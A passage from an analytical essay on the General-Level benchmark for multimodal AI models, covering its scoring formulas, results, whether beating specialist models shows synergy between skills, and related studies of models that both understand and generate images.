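Results from a Scope D board only support claims about one skill, even if the model appears on a leaderboard for generalists. Only Scope A tests the range implied by the name General-Level.

### How the code calculates the scores

General-Level posted its scoring code in mid-2025. The code handles images, video, audio and 3D separately and then averages the four results. Within one modality, let $M$ be the number of comprehension tasks and $N$ the number of generation tasks, and let $\sigma_i$ be the model's score on task $i$. The Level 2 score is the mean of the two averages:

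$$S_2 = \frac{1}{2}\left( \frac{1}{M}\sum_{\text{comprehension}} \sigma_i + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{generation}} \sigma_i \right)$$

A task the model can't attempt adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $M$ or $N$, so it has the same effect as a score of zero.

For Level 3, the code keeps a score only if it is at least as high as the specialist reference score, and otherwise replaces it with zero. Let $S_C$ be the average of the resulting comprehension scores and $S_G$ the average of the resulting generation scores. Level 3 is their ordinary mean and Level 4 their harmonic mean:

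$$S_3 = \frac{S_C + S_G}{2}, \qquad S_4 = \frac{2\, S_C\, S_G}{S_C + S_G}$$

If either $S_C$ or $S_G$ is zero, the code sets $S_4$ to zero.

Suppose an invented model takes six image tasks:

| Task | Specialist reference | Model | Counts at Level 2 | Counts at Levels 3 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions | 80 | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Counting | 70 | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Reading text | 60 | 66 | 66 | 66 |
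| Outlining objects | 90 | not supported | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing from a description | 50 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Editing a picture | 40 | 44 | 44 | 44 |

The first four are comprehension tasks. At Level 2, comprehension averages $(85 + 65 + 66 + 0)/4 = 54$ and generation averages $(30 + 44)/2 = 37$, so the score is 45.5. At Level 3, the comprehension average falls to $(85 + 66)/4 = 37.75$ and the generation average to $44/2 = 22$, so the score is 29.9. The Level 4 score is $2 \times 37.75 \times 22 / (37.75 + 22) = 27.8$.

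If the model's editing score falls from 44 to 39, below the reference of 40, its Level 2 score drops only slightly, from 45.5 to 44.3. Its Level 3 score drops from 29.9 to 18.9, and its Level 4 score drops from 27.8 to zero because the model no longer succeeds at any generation task.

The code then averages each level's score over the four modalities. If this model handles only images, it gets zero for video, audio and 3D, so its overall scores are 11.4 at Level 2, 7.5 at Level 3 and 6.9 at Level 4.

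Language tasks enter only at Level 5. The code again replaces every score below its reference with zero, averages over all the language tasks to get $S_L$, and uses the result to scale down the overall Level 4 score:

$$S_5 = S_4 \times \frac{S_L}{100}$$

Suppose the references for three language tasks are 90, 80 and 70, and the model scores 92, 78 and 70. The last score counts because a tie is enough. $S_L$ is then $(92 + 0 + 70)/3 = 54$, and the Level 5 score is $6.9 \times 0.54$, or about 3.8.

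Because ties count, the code doesn't enforce Zhang's rule about dispatchers. A program that sent each task to the specialist that set its reference score would match every reference score and get high scores at Levels 3 and 4 without any synergy.

### Why a score can't rise from one level to the next

Fei and colleagues want each level to be harder than the one below it, so that a model's score falls as the level rises. The formulas in the code ensure only that the score never increases from one level to the next, so it can stay the same.

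From Level 2 to Level 3, each task either keeps its score or drops to zero, and the number of tasks stays the same, so the average can't increase. It stays the same only if the model reaches the reference on every task where it scored above zero.

From Level 3 to Level 4, the ordinary mean gives way to the harmonic mean, which is never larger. The difference between them is

$$\frac{S_C + S_G}{2} - \frac{2\,S_C\,S_G}{S_C + S_G} = \frac{(S_C - S_G)^2}{2\,(S_C + S_G)}$$

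A square can't be negative, so $S_3$ is always at least as large as $S_4$. In the image example, the two averages are 15.75 points apart, and $S_4$ is 2.1 points lower than $S_3$. The two scores are the same when the averages are equal, and $S_4$ falls to zero if either average is zero.

To get the Level 5 score, the code multiplies the Level 4 score by $S_L/100$, which is at most 1 because language scores can't exceed 100. All of these inequalities hold in every modality, so they also hold after averaging over modalities.

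This property depends on how task scores are averaged at Levels 2 and 3, which changed during the project. Zhang's 2024 formulas pool all the comprehension and generation tasks into one average, while the later formulas average each group separately and then take the mean of the two. Suppose a modality has nine comprehension tasks and one generation task, with $S_C$ at 20 and $S_G$ at 80. The pooled Level 3 score is $(9 \times 20 + 80)/10 = 26$, but the Level 4 score is 32, so a model could score higher at the supposedly harder level. With the later formula, the Level 3 score is 50, which is above the Level 4 score.

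The change also alters each task's weight. In the image example, pooling gives every task a sixth of the weight and produces a Level 2 score of 48.3. The code gives each of the two generation tasks a quarter of the weight and each of the four comprehension tasks an eighth. The framework therefore encourages developers to build models that generate as well as comprehend, even when a modality has few generation tasks.

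### What it takes to reach a level

A model's level is the highest one at which it has a valid score, and in the code, any score above zero is valid. One success is enough for Level 3. For Level 4, a model needs one comprehension success and one generation success in the same modality. A model that succeeds only at understanding images and generating sound scores zero at Level 4, because each modality has a zero for either comprehension or generation.

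A model that succeeds on very few tasks can reach a higher level than one that succeeds on many. Suppose a modality has 100 comprehension tasks and 100 generation tasks. One model beats the specialist on every comprehension task, with an average of 90, but can't generate anything. It scores 45 at Level 3 and doesn't reach Level 4. Another model reaches the specialist's score on only two tasks, with 80 on a comprehension task and 60 on a generation task. It scores 0.7 at both Level 3 and Level 4. Readers need the score as well as the level, because the level doesn't show how few tasks the second model succeeded on.

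Chance can also decide a model's level. For a task with 464 questions, each marked right or wrong, the standard error of a model's score is up to 2.3 points. Suppose a model is truly 2 points worse than the specialist on each of 20 such tasks. If we treat the specialists' scores as exact, the model has about a 19% chance of reaching the specialist's score on any given task by luck, and about a 99% chance of doing so on at least one.

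When a model beats the best specialist on a task, the code adds the model's whole score, not its margin over the specialist. A model that gets 95 where the specialist got 94.9 adds 95 points to the sum, while one that gets 40 on a hard task where the specialist got 20 adds only 40, although doubling the specialist's score seems much more impressive. High scores at Level 3 therefore come most easily from tasks on which all models do well.

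The scores have a clear advantage over the Epoch Capabilities Index and other scales estimated from a population of models, because they depend only on the model's own results and the specialist references, so adding more generalists can't change them. A better specialist can still change them. If a new picture editor raised the editing reference from 40 to 45, the model in the example would fall from 27.8 to zero at Level 4, even though the model itself hadn't changed.

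### How more than 100 models did

Fei and colleagues applied the framework to over 100 models. Okonkwo dates the evaluation to December 2024 in *GPT-4V Only Reaches Level-2?*, an annotated repost of an announcement about the ranking. The repost also mentions Qwen2.5-VL-72B, which came out in January 2025, so the developers may have added some results later. The preprint followed in May 2025.

Most models were at Levels 2 and 3, only a few reached Level 4, and none reached Level 5. The repost lists Unified-IO-2-XXL, AnyGPT and NExT-GPT-V1.5 as the top three by Level 2 score. It lists Sa2VA-26B, LLaVA-OneVision-72B and the Qwen2-VL-72B series at Level 3, and Mini-Gemini, Vitron-V1 and Emu2-37B at Level 4. Zhang's 2024 slides also put Mini-Gemini, Vitron and Emu2-37B at Level 4.

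GPT-4V's position is less clear than the repost's headline suggests. The same article lists GPT-4V, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 among the models that don't rank highly at Level 3, and Zhang's slides give GPT-4V and GPT-4o as examples of Level 3. Any model with a Level 3 score also has a Level 2 score, so it can appear in both lists. GPT-4V probably reached the specialist reference scores on a few tasks, which is enough for Level 3 but not for a high score there.

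Most people would not have called the Level 2 leaders the strongest models of the time, largely because the scoring rewards breadth. A model that did every image comprehension task perfectly and nothing else would get 50 for images and 12.5 overall. Fei and colleagues report that most of the models supported only one modality besides language, and that only a few, such as NExT-GPT-1.5 and Unified-IO-2, were broad. A broad model can therefore rank above GPT-4V at Level 2 even if GPT-4V is better at every task both can attempt.

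The low scores have the same explanation. According to the repost, models at Level 2 typically scored 10 to 20 points in a single modality. A model could get 15 by averaging 60 on half of a modality's comprehension tasks and supporting no other tasks. A low score may mean that a model is narrow, weak, or both. The code's output helps distinguish these cases by listing how many tasks a model supports and how many references it reaches.

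Few of the generalists surpassed specialists, and most were better at comprehension than generation. Fei and colleagues attribute this gap to the greater complexity and training cost of generation. Vitron-V1 was one of the few that balanced the two well. Fei and Zhang are among Vitron's developers, and the framework rewards the kind of model they build. This is not evidence of unfair scoring, since the formulas are public and apply equally to every model.

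Mini-Gemini, an open research model unrelated to Google's Gemini, showed the strongest synergy between comprehension and generation. Its advantage was mainly in images, so the result doesn't show that comprehension and generation support each other in video, sound or 3D.

Fei and colleagues also found that synergy was stronger in generation tasks and among closely related skills, and strongest between images and video. Language helped the other modalities, but no other modality significantly improved language. They conclude that models often struggle to transfer knowledge between different types of tasks or data. The scores show only which specialists the models matched, so this conclusion also assumes that a model with more transfer would have matched more of them.

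### Why nobody reached Level 5

Zhang offers some reasons why models stall below Level 5. A model can answer a question about a picture after discarding most of the visual detail and keeping what matches the words, but it has to preserve that detail to generate a picture. Zhang also argues that the patches a model cuts an image into are more like letters than words. A phrase such as "a man" can grow into "an old white man in black clothes", each addition building on the last, but neighbouring patches don't combine in this way. If so, training on images would do little to improve language. The ranking doesn't test these hypotheses.

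The formulas suggest a simpler reason for the empty top level. A model with a Level 4 score above zero needs to match only one language specialist on one task to score above zero at Level 5. If the ranking followed the published code, none of the few models at Level 4 did. These were mostly research models that could generate images. Stronger language models such as GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 could not generate images, so they could not get past Level 3 that way. In late 2024, then, different models seem to have met the two requirements for Level 5, if any did.

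That may no longer be true, but the ranking is out of date. General-Level's *Leaderboards and Benchmarks for MLLM* lists the latest test set updates as July and August 2025. Good First Issue's *Path to Multimodal Generalist* records a change to the project website's code on 2 April 2026, but no published ranking seems to include a model from 2026. According to the repost, the developers expected the first signs of total synergy from a multimodal version of GPT-5. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 but doesn't seem to have a published General-Level score.

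A current model that generates images could reach Level 5 with one success each in understanding images, generating or editing them, and language. Its score might be tiny, and each of these successes could come from separate training.

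## Whether beating specialists shows that skills reinforce each other

Retraining a finished generalist without some of its tasks is impractical, so Fei and colleagues take it as evidence of synergy when a generalist at least matches the best specialist's score. In a list of future work, Fei calls this a simplification and says a different measure could better reflect how modalities work together.

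### What a win over a specialist can mean

Three scores matter for Tessera's chart reading. $G$ is Tessera's own score and $R$ is the specialist reference score. $T$ is the score Tessera would have got if its developer had trained the same network on the same chart data and nothing else. The gap between Tessera and the specialist then has two parts:

$$G - R = (G - T) + (T - R)$$

The first part, $G - T$, is transfer, meaning how much the other tasks improved or worsened Tessera's chart reading. The second part, $T - R$, reflects differences in size, data and design between Tessera and the specialist, and doesn't depend on the other tasks. General-Level checks only whether the total is zero or more, and nobody outside the company knows $T$.

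The four cases below are invented. They follow from the subtraction, not from any published test.

| Case | Specialist ($R$) | Same model, this task only ($T$) | Generalist ($G$) | Transfer ($G - T$) | Credit for synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Much larger generalist | 70 | 78 | 76 | −2 | Yes |
| Weak specialist | 40 | 60 | 60 | 0 | Yes |
| Strong specialist | 90 | 75 | 85 | +10 | No |
| Dispatcher | 70 | 70 | 70 | 0 | Yes |

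The larger generalist beats the specialist by six points. Its size added eight points and its other tasks lowered its score by two, so General-Level would record synergy even though the tasks interfered with each other. The generalist compared with a strong specialist gets no credit because it is still five points short, even though its other tasks raised its score by ten points, more than in any other row.

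If a specialist has reached the best possible score on a task, a generalist can at most tie it, however much the generalist's skills help one another. Credit for synergy therefore depends partly on how far the specialists fall short of the best possible score. As specialists improve, generalists will seem to have less synergy even if their skills help one another as much as before.

Research on medical images shows that the results of such comparisons depend heavily on which specialist is chosen. In *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested 18 models on 12 public datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. They paired general-purpose models with medical models of the same design and similar size. The medical models did better mainly on the kinds of image they had trained on, and even there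 their advantage varied between datasets and model families. After a little extra training on the task, the general-purpose models often matched or beat the best medical models that had not had this training.

A generalist that loses to a specialist can therefore beat it after a short round of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning trains the generalist on the task itself, so the new win isn't evidence that learning other tasks has started to help. Zhong and colleagues also don't treat an advantage on a single dataset as firm evidence of specialisation, partly because a model's undisclosed training data may contain material from the test. The same caution should apply to a single win that General-Level counts as synergy. Their comparison differs somewhat from General-Level's, though, because their specialists cover whole areas of medicine, while General-Level's usually do one task.

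### A dispatcher at the top of the ranking

The dispatcher in the table passes each task to the specialist that set the reference score, so it always ties, and General-Level's code gives credit for ties.

The six image tasks used earlier to explain the scoring show how well it would do. The specialist reference scores averaged 75 on the four comprehension tasks and 45 on the two generation tasks. A dispatcher would get exactly those averages:

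| System | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generalist from the earlier example | 45.5 | 29.9 | 27.8 |
| Dispatcher | 60 | 60 | 56.3 |

If the dispatcher had the same averages in video, audio and 3D, its overall Level 4 score would also be 56.3. With specialist references of 90, 80 and 70 on the three language tasks, its Level 5 score would be 80% of that, or 45. None of the more than 100 real models that Fei and colleagues ranked reached Level 5, so the dispatcher would rank first at the level that is supposed to show total synergy, even though it has none.

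Requiring a score above the reference would reduce this dispatcher's score to zero at Level 3 and beyond, but a developer could easily get around that rule by fine-tuning a slightly better specialist for each task and putting those behind the dispatcher. Even the old specialists would sometimes pass. An image generator that starts from random noise gets a slightly different score on each run, so a second run would beat its earlier result about half the time.

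### How far the replies go

A defender of General-Level can answer that a dispatcher isn't one model. Fei's definition of a generalist requires a single model, and Zhang explicitly excludes dispatchers. But Fei's examples of generalists also include multimodal agents, which may call other models, and Fei lists a "pipeline agent" as one design for combining comprehension and generation. It is also unclear whether an MLLM counts as one model if it passes its internal representation to a separate diffusion model to draw a picture.

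Requiring a single model would exclude the dispatcher, but it wouldn't show that the model's skills help one another. Many large models use a *mixture of experts*, in which a small router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. For example, Intern-S1-Pro, a scientific model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, has a trillion parameters but uses only about 22 billion of them for each token. In an extreme case, a developer could train each expert on a different task, train the router to recognise the tasks, and save everything as one model. The result would meet the single-model requirement but behave like a dispatcher. Real experts don't usually divide the work so neatly, because the router chooses them token by token and the developer trains them together. But to find out whether the parts share what they learn, we would have to examine how they were trained, as well as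 check that they form a single model.

Another reply is that specialists are trained for the task, so a generalist that beats them without that training must have some other advantage. But outsiders can't check whether a closed model such as GPT-4V was trained on the task's public training set. Even if it wasn't, its advantage may simply be its size.

Fei and colleagues could also point out that they treat a win as evidence of synergy rather than proof. They assume only that a model with stronger synergy is more likely to beat specialists. Suppose models with strong synergy beat the specialist on 30% of tasks and models without it on 20%. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that a model had strong synergy should then raise that to 60% after a single win. Wins on different tasks aren't independent, because a very large model has the same advantage on every task, so a long run of wins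 isn't the overwhelming evidence it would otherwise be.

This reply works better for comparisons between similar models. If two generalists have the same size and nearly the same training data, but one reaches twice as many reference scores, a difference in synergy becomes a more plausible explanation. General-Level's ranking mixes models of very different sizes, so it can't rule out the simpler explanation.

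### Intern-S1-Pro against a biology specialist

A generalist and a specialist sometimes train on the same data, which removes one difference between them. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) compares its trillion-parameter generalist with Biology-Instruction, a specialist in DNA, RNA and protein sequences. Both models trained on the same underlying biological dataset, though the Intern-S1-Pro team rewrote the dataset's text to read more fluently.

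The generalist averaged 52.45 across 21 tasks, and the specialist averaged 39.24. The generalist scored higher on 17 tasks, all of which would count as signs of synergy under General-Level's rule. Two protein tasks account for nearly half of its total advantage. It scored 78.14 to the specialist's 2.57 on predicting how brightly a protein glows, and 72.70 to 19.79 on classifying enzymes by function. Without those two tasks, its average lead is 7.8 points.

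The team concludes that combining general and specialised abilities is "a synergistic process" that makes the model better at professional work. The comparison alone can't support that conclusion, because the models differed in size and in the wording of their data as well as in general training, and the team also credits its model's larger size. Intern-S1-Pro had also been trained on more biology, since its earlier training included about 270 billion tokens of captioned scientific images, some of them from the life sciences.

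Two further training runs would separate these explanations. Retraining the specialist on the rewritten text would show how much the wording contributed. Training a trillion-parameter model on the biological data alone would give the missing score, $T$. If that model also averaged about 52, the general training would have added nothing to the biology score.

Some results suggest that the skills may even have interfered with one another. On sorting non-coding RNA into families, the generalist scored 34.50 and the specialist 63.09. According to the report, mixing scientific and general data can cause *negative transfer*, in which learning one thing makes a model worse at another. To limit this, the team added different prefixes to the two kinds of training data so that the model would process them in separate contexts. Part of the model's success may therefore come from keeping some of its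 skills separate.

### Training with and without a second modality

Researchers can't rerun GPT-4V's training, but they can train smaller models from scratch and change only the mixture of data. *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models* (Aghajanyan et al., 2023) does this for pairs of modalities. It compares the *loss* of each mixed model, which is lower the better the model predicts the next token, with that of two separate models, each trained on one modality with as many tokens of it as the mixed model saw. Two modalities are in *competition* if the mixed model does worse than the separate ones, and in *synergy* if it does better.

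In outline, their formula for the loss of a mixed model is

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \frac{L_i + L_j}{2} - C_{i,j} + \text{competition}(N, D)$$

$L_i$ and $L_j$ are the losses of the separate models. $C_{i,j}$ is the benefit of combining modalities $i$ and $j$, which is constant in the formula. The last term is the increase in loss from making the modalities share one network, and it shrinks as the number of parameters, $N$, and the amount of data, $D$, increase.

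For example, suppose two separate models have an average loss of 3.00, and training one model on both modalities has a benefit of 0.10. If competition adds 0.25 in a small network, the mixed model's loss is 3.15, which is worse than training separately. If competition adds only 0.04 in a much larger network, the loss is 2.94, and the modalities help each other. The *competition barrier* is the point at which the benefit equals the loss added by competition. Aghajanyan and colleagues used their formula to predict how large a model of speech and text would have to be to cross the barrier, then trained one that did.

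That directly demonstrates synergy in the strict sense, and it suggests that results from small models can understate the gains in larger ones. But $C_{i,j}$ is a single number for each pair, so it doesn't show whether both modalities benefited. If speech improved a lot and text became slightly worse, the average loss would still fall. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) gives each direction its own coefficient, so images can help text by a different amount than text helps images. It also accounts for repeated data and for interference among three modalities. The full formula generalised better than versions that left out any one of these additions.

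It is hard to change a data mixture without changing anything else. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that several earlier studies added plain text to a set of captioned images. This lowered the share of captioned images but also increased the total amount of data, so either change could have caused the results. Similarly, adding captioned images also adds text, so a model that writes better afterwards may have learned from the captions rather than from the images. *More Than Seeing* (2026) therefore keeps the accompanying text the same in every condition and varies what the model sees.

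### What images do for language, and language for images

In the controlled studies of 2026, training on language improved vision. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) raised the share of language in the training mixture from zero to 80% while keeping the amount of visual data fixed. Every measure of visual understanding improved at each step, and extra training on images can't explain the improvement. The added text also made the models better at generating images, even without a written description, so better understanding of the request can't be the only benefit.

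Training on images helps language much less. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) compared models trained on the same amount of text but different amounts of multimodal data. Their average accuracy on 16 text benchmarks was about the same whatever the proportion of multimodal data. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also reports that adding visual data barely changed text performance. Neither study found the damage to language that many developers had feared, or the broad improvement that Level 5 of General-Level is meant to detect.

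One clear exception appears in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, where models trained with multimodal data were better at spatial reasoning on questions written entirely in text. The difference was marginal in models with 71 million and 128 million parameters and widened considerably in models of up to 3 billion. This looks like real transfer from visual training to text tasks, although some of it could come from captions that describe where things are. If the trend continues, much larger models would gain more, but results from models of up to 3 billion parameters are a weak basis for predictions about models hundreds of times larger.

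The spatial result also shows that a mean over 16 benchmarks can hide a gain on one kind of question if scores on the others don't change. Fei and colleagues found that language helped other modalities but that none of them significantly improved language. The controlled studies support that as a general pattern, which counts in favour of their specialist comparison. But the comparison could easily miss a gain like the spatial one, because it doesn't count better spatial reasoning until the model reaches the best language specialist's score.

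Transfer within vision seems stronger. *Beyond Language Modeling* fine-tuned models to answer questions about images after different kinds of earlier training. Models trained earlier on several kinds of data did better than those trained only on text, and varied training also helped more than adding data for the task itself. Even video without labels helped, and since it has no captions, that improvement can't have come from extra text.

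This is the best support for the idea behind General-Level. It shows that a generalist can do better at a task because of what it learned elsewhere, and that more training on the task itself doesn't provide the same benefit. Some of the wins that General-Level counts are therefore probably due to synergy, but we can't tell which ones from the ranking. The result also only half meets General-Level's definition of synergy as mutual improvement, because language helped vision a lot but vision barely helped language.

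### Synergy between two inputs

Researchers also use "synergy" to describe how a model answers a question, not how it trains. *MIBench* (Miao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for the ability to combine an image and a text to reach an answer that neither contains alone. For example, the text might state that the player whose shirt matches the ball goes first, and the model would need the picture to see the colours of the shirts and the ball.

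The two kinds of synergy can occur separately. If a developer freezes the language model and trains only the connector, training on images can't improve the model's writing, but the finished system may still be able to apply a written rule to a picture. Conversely, the models that became better at spatial reasoning in text showed transfer on questions without pictures, which didn't require combining images with text.

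MIBench has 2,980 items in 32 tasks, and every item includes an image and a text. The model needs both to answer 974 of them. In the rest, only the image or the text contains the answer, and Miao and colleagues pair it with five versions of the other, from a helpful hint to a misleading one. This tests whether the model relies on the right source.

The 22 open models scored between 30.5% and 61.4% on the items that require both sources. The leading closed models were tested on a smaller version with 100 such items. Gemini 3 Pro scored 81% on these and GPT-5.2 scored 70%, compared with 60% for Qwen3-VL-235B, the best open model. All of these models have successors, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

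The closed models had more trouble using images than text. Gemini 3 Pro scored 71.7% when the answer was in the image and 87.2% when it was in the text. The closed models gave the same answer across all five versions of an item about 80% of the time when they had to rely on the text, but about half the time when they had to rely on the image. Miao and colleagues attribute this text bias to the language models at the core of most MLLMs, and suspect that strong language skills also explain much of the closed models' success at combining sources.

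They conclude that size alone won't produce deep collaboration between image and text, but their scores for the Qwen2.5-VL family are more encouraging. On items that require both image and text, the score rose from 37.8% with 3 billion parameters to 45.0% with 7 billion, 51.3% with 32 billion and 56.4% with 72 billion. Their conclusion fits the harder items better, since accuracy on those stayed below 50% even in the largest version.

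They also report that "native" models, which train on images and text together from the start, do badly. Chameleon-7B scored 37.1% and Emu3-8B 30.5%. But both date from 2024, and *From Mirage to Grounding* classes Gemini as native too. If that includes Gemini 3 Pro, a native model has the highest score on these items, and the other two probably do badly more because of their data and training than because they are native.

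Some items meant to require both sources do not. The hardest group comes from existing science and mathematics benchmarks, including MMMU-Pro, and models can answer many MMMU-Pro questions without the image. Open models did better on this group than on a supposedly easier one about everyday scenes. Miao and colleagues suggest that the models may often solve the science questions from knowledge they already have. The everyday items, which the researchers wrote for this purpose, are therefore the better test.

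Fei wants General-Bench to include more tasks that require a model to switch between modalities and reason over several turns. These would make the suite a better test of how models use images and text together, but they wouldn't show whether learning from one had improved a model's performance on the other. Testing that still requires comparing versions of the model trained with and without the first.

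## Whether models that understand images can also produce them, and the reverse

Measuring transfer properly requires training a model more than once. It is easier to gather evidence by testing whether one finished model can both draw and interpret the same content. Most people who can draw a clock at ten past four can also read one, because both tasks depend on knowing what the hands mean. If Tessera could draw the clock but misread it, its developer would have reason to suspect that it had learned to make pictures of clocks without learning to tell the time. Level 4 of General-Level also rewards success at both understanding and generation, but the tasks can be unrelated.

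### Drawing a clock and reading one

The argument's weak point is its assumption that abilities linked in people are also linked in models. Suppose almost every clock in a model's training photos showed ten past ten. The model could learn to draw beautiful clocks at that time without learning where the hands go at ten past four, which rarely happens when a person learns to draw clocks.

People who can draw something can usually recognise it, but the reverse is much less reliable. Nearly everyone can recognise a friend's face, but few can draw it, because drawing also takes a trained hand. A model similarly needs a decoder that gets every part of the picture right, so one that reads clocks correctly but draws them badly may still understand them perfectly well. Drawing clocks correctly but misreading them is a more informative failure, because people who can draw a clock showing any given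 time can nearly always read one.

How the two abilities are joined also matters. Emu3 uses one network to predict both text and image tokens. Janus-Pro uses one language model for both tasks but encodes images differently for each. UniWorld-V1 attaches a diffusion decoder to a frozen vision-language model, so training for image generation can't change how the vision-language model interprets images. Researchers call all of these *unified models*, and sometimes extend the term to a pair of separate products, such as GPT-4.1 writing prompts for GPT-image. High scores on both understanding and generation are weak evidence that such a pair shares knowledge, since each model could have achieved its score without the other.

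### The Generative AI Paradox

The best-known early study of the mismatch is *The Generative AI Paradox* (West and colleagues, 2023). Its hypothesis compares models with people. If $g$ is performance at producing something and $u$ is performance at understanding it, then for a given task

$$g(\text{human}) = g(\text{model}) \;\Rightarrow\; u(\text{human}) - u(\text{model}) > \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a reasonably large gap. In words, a person who writes or draws as well as the model should understand the result noticeably better than the model does.

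West and colleagues tested understanding by asking models to pick the right response from several options and to answer questions about text or pictures that a model had produced. On 10 of 13 language datasets, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 beat people at writing a response but lost to them at choosing one. GPT-4 picked the right summary of an article every time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People were accurate in both cases.

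The evidence on pictures is weaker. Midjourney generated the pictures, while separate models such as CLIP and BLIP-2 chose among pictures and answered questions about them, so the experiment can't show that any one model draws better than it understands. West and colleagues also didn't ask people to draw. They assumed that an average person would do worse than Midjourney, which is surely true of style but less obviously true of getting the number of objects right. Midjourney was in fact less accurate than the models that chose among pictures, so the paradox appears in the vision results only by comparison with people.

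They suggest that training explains the pattern, because it rewards a model for reproducing expert work and rewards understanding only where it helps the model do so. All the models they tested are now obsolete, and many newer systems can both interpret and produce images, which allows a more direct test.

Benchmarks for models that both understand and generate images test whether a model scores well at both, whether it succeeds at both on the same items, or whether it does better at one by using the other. Only the last can provide evidence that one ability helps the other.

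### High scores on both sides

In *MME-Unify*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 unified models on 4,104 items covering comprehension, generation and tasks that mix the two. Gemini 2.0 Flash led with an average of 45.57 out of 100, and the best open model scored 37.17. No model was best at everything, and the rankings differed considerably between the three parts. In early 2025, then, how well a model understood images was a poor guide to how well it could produce them, and vice versa.

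Wang, Jiao and colleagues (2025) built the drawing tasks in *OmniGenBench* from comprehension questions in MEGA-Bench. They combined each question with its answer and rewrote the pair as a request for a picture. GPT-4o then wrote more requests in the same style, and three people had to approve each one. The benchmark has 57 kinds of task, but it scores only the pictures.

GPT-4o scored between 63.7 and 92.5 on the six categories of the image-generation benchmark, compared with 54.21 on MEGA-Bench. These scores don't show that GPT-4o generates images better than it understands them, because only some MEGA-Bench tasks can be reversed and the two benchmarks use different scoring methods.

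Comparisons within OmniGenBench are more useful. On pictures that require knowledge of the world, such as famous landmarks, Imagen 3, which only produces images, scored 85.1 and GPT-4o scored 85.0. On pictures of what would happen next in a situation, such as a cigarette end being dropped in a forest, Imagen 3 scored 42.7 and GPT-4o scored 82.5. A pure image generator can evidently learn what many things look like, but a system that can also reason seems better at working out what to draw.

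### Success on the same items

MME-Unify includes mixed tasks that test image understanding and generation together. A model must choose a text answer and produce a picture, for example by drawing an extra line on a geometry diagram and then solving the problem. The score *acc* is the average of the two accuracies, and *acc+* is the share of items on which the model gets both right.

If a model gets 60% of the answers and 50% of the pictures right, its acc is 55%, but its acc+, which requires both to be right, could be anything from 10% to 50%. If the two were independent, acc+ would be about 30%. A much higher figure would suggest that the model uses the same knowledge for both, although some items may be easy in both forms.

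*Uni-MMMU* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also scores text and images separately, on 885 items in eight tasks. In one task, a model must find its way through a maze and draw the maze after every move. GPT-4.1 with GPT-image gave the complete correct path for 18.1% of the mazes, but drew every step correctly for only 0.7%. So for at least 17.4% of the mazes, it found the path but did not draw every step correctly.

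The gap was also large in science, where models had to predict the result of a process, such as mixing two chemicals, and draw it. Nano Banana, Google's image model, described the result correctly in 79.6% of cases and drew it correctly in 43.9%, so in at least 35.7% of cases it described the result correctly but drew it wrong. Failing to draw something it can describe is less telling than the reverse, since a person can also recognise a face without being able to draw it. The picture also had to preserve the original scene, so some of these errors are probably editing mistakes rather than misunderstandings of the science.

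### Whether thinking first improves the picture

*RealUnify* (Shi, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a model's understanding helps it produce images and whether producing images helps it understand. It uses 600 drawing tasks that require reasoning and 400 questions that a picture might make easier. Models did the tasks directly and then in two steps. For a drawing task, the model first solved the problem in writing and then used that answer as the prompt for the picture.

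Every open model tested this way improved on average, though some gained only 0.2 points. Bagel, an open model from ByteDance, improved most, from 32.7% to 47.7%. Two of the six kinds of task account for about two-thirds of that gain. Bagel's score rose from 7% to 40% on tasks where it had to work out what a piece of code specified, and from 46% to 74% on world knowledge.

Bagel evidently had knowledge that it didn't use when it generated images directly. Shi and colleagues conclude that putting two abilities in one model doesn't by itself make them work together. The two-step result does show that understanding can help generation, but the help comes through written text, which one model can also pass to another. When Gemini 2.5 Pro did the reasoning and GPT-Image-1 generated the images, the pair scored 72.7%, higher than any unified model in the study.

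### Whether drawing first improves the answer

On the RealUnify benchmark, models mostly gave worse answers when they had to draw first. The average score of every open model that could do so fell, with Bagel's dropping from 39.3% to 35.8% and Ovis-U1's from 39.0% to 29.5%. One of the tasks asks about the contents of an image cut into shuffled pieces, where drawing the image in its proper order should help.

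Stronger models had the same problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 54.8% alone and 31.8% when it answered from pictures drawn by GPT-Image-1. Its score rose only on navigation, from 43% to 50%.

Zou and colleagues are more optimistic. They compared GPT-4.1 answering alone, answering with GPT-image's pictures, and answering with correct pictures supplied by the testers:

| Task | No pictures | GPT-image's pictures | Correct pictures |
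|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw (two options) | 78.0% | 80.0% | 98.0% |
| Maze, complete path | 9.4% | 18.1% | 24.8% |
| Sliding puzzle, complete solution | 2.4% | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Geometry | 16.4% | 17.1% | 27.8% |

The paper concludes that even imperfect pictures help, and that drawing is the main bottleneck. Only the maze result gives much support to the first claim. The percentages suggest a set of about 150 mazes, so the model solved only about 13 more, and its share of correct individual moves fell from 56.1% to 49.0%. The jigsaw results fit the second claim well. But even with perfect pictures, the model failed three-quarters of the mazes and nearly all the sliding puzzles, so drawing can't be the only problem.

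Zhu, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Visual Generation Help Visual Understanding in Unified Multimodal Models?*, reach the opposite conclusion about the bottleneck. They sorted six kinds of puzzle by difficulty and supplied correct visual aids, such as a grid with coordinates laid over a maze. Most open unified models still scored near zero. Qwen3.5-9B, which reads images but doesn't draw them, made much better use of the grid. Its score rose from 25% with written reasoning to 90% on easy mazes and from zero to 33.3% on medium ones, but it reached only 6% on hard ones.

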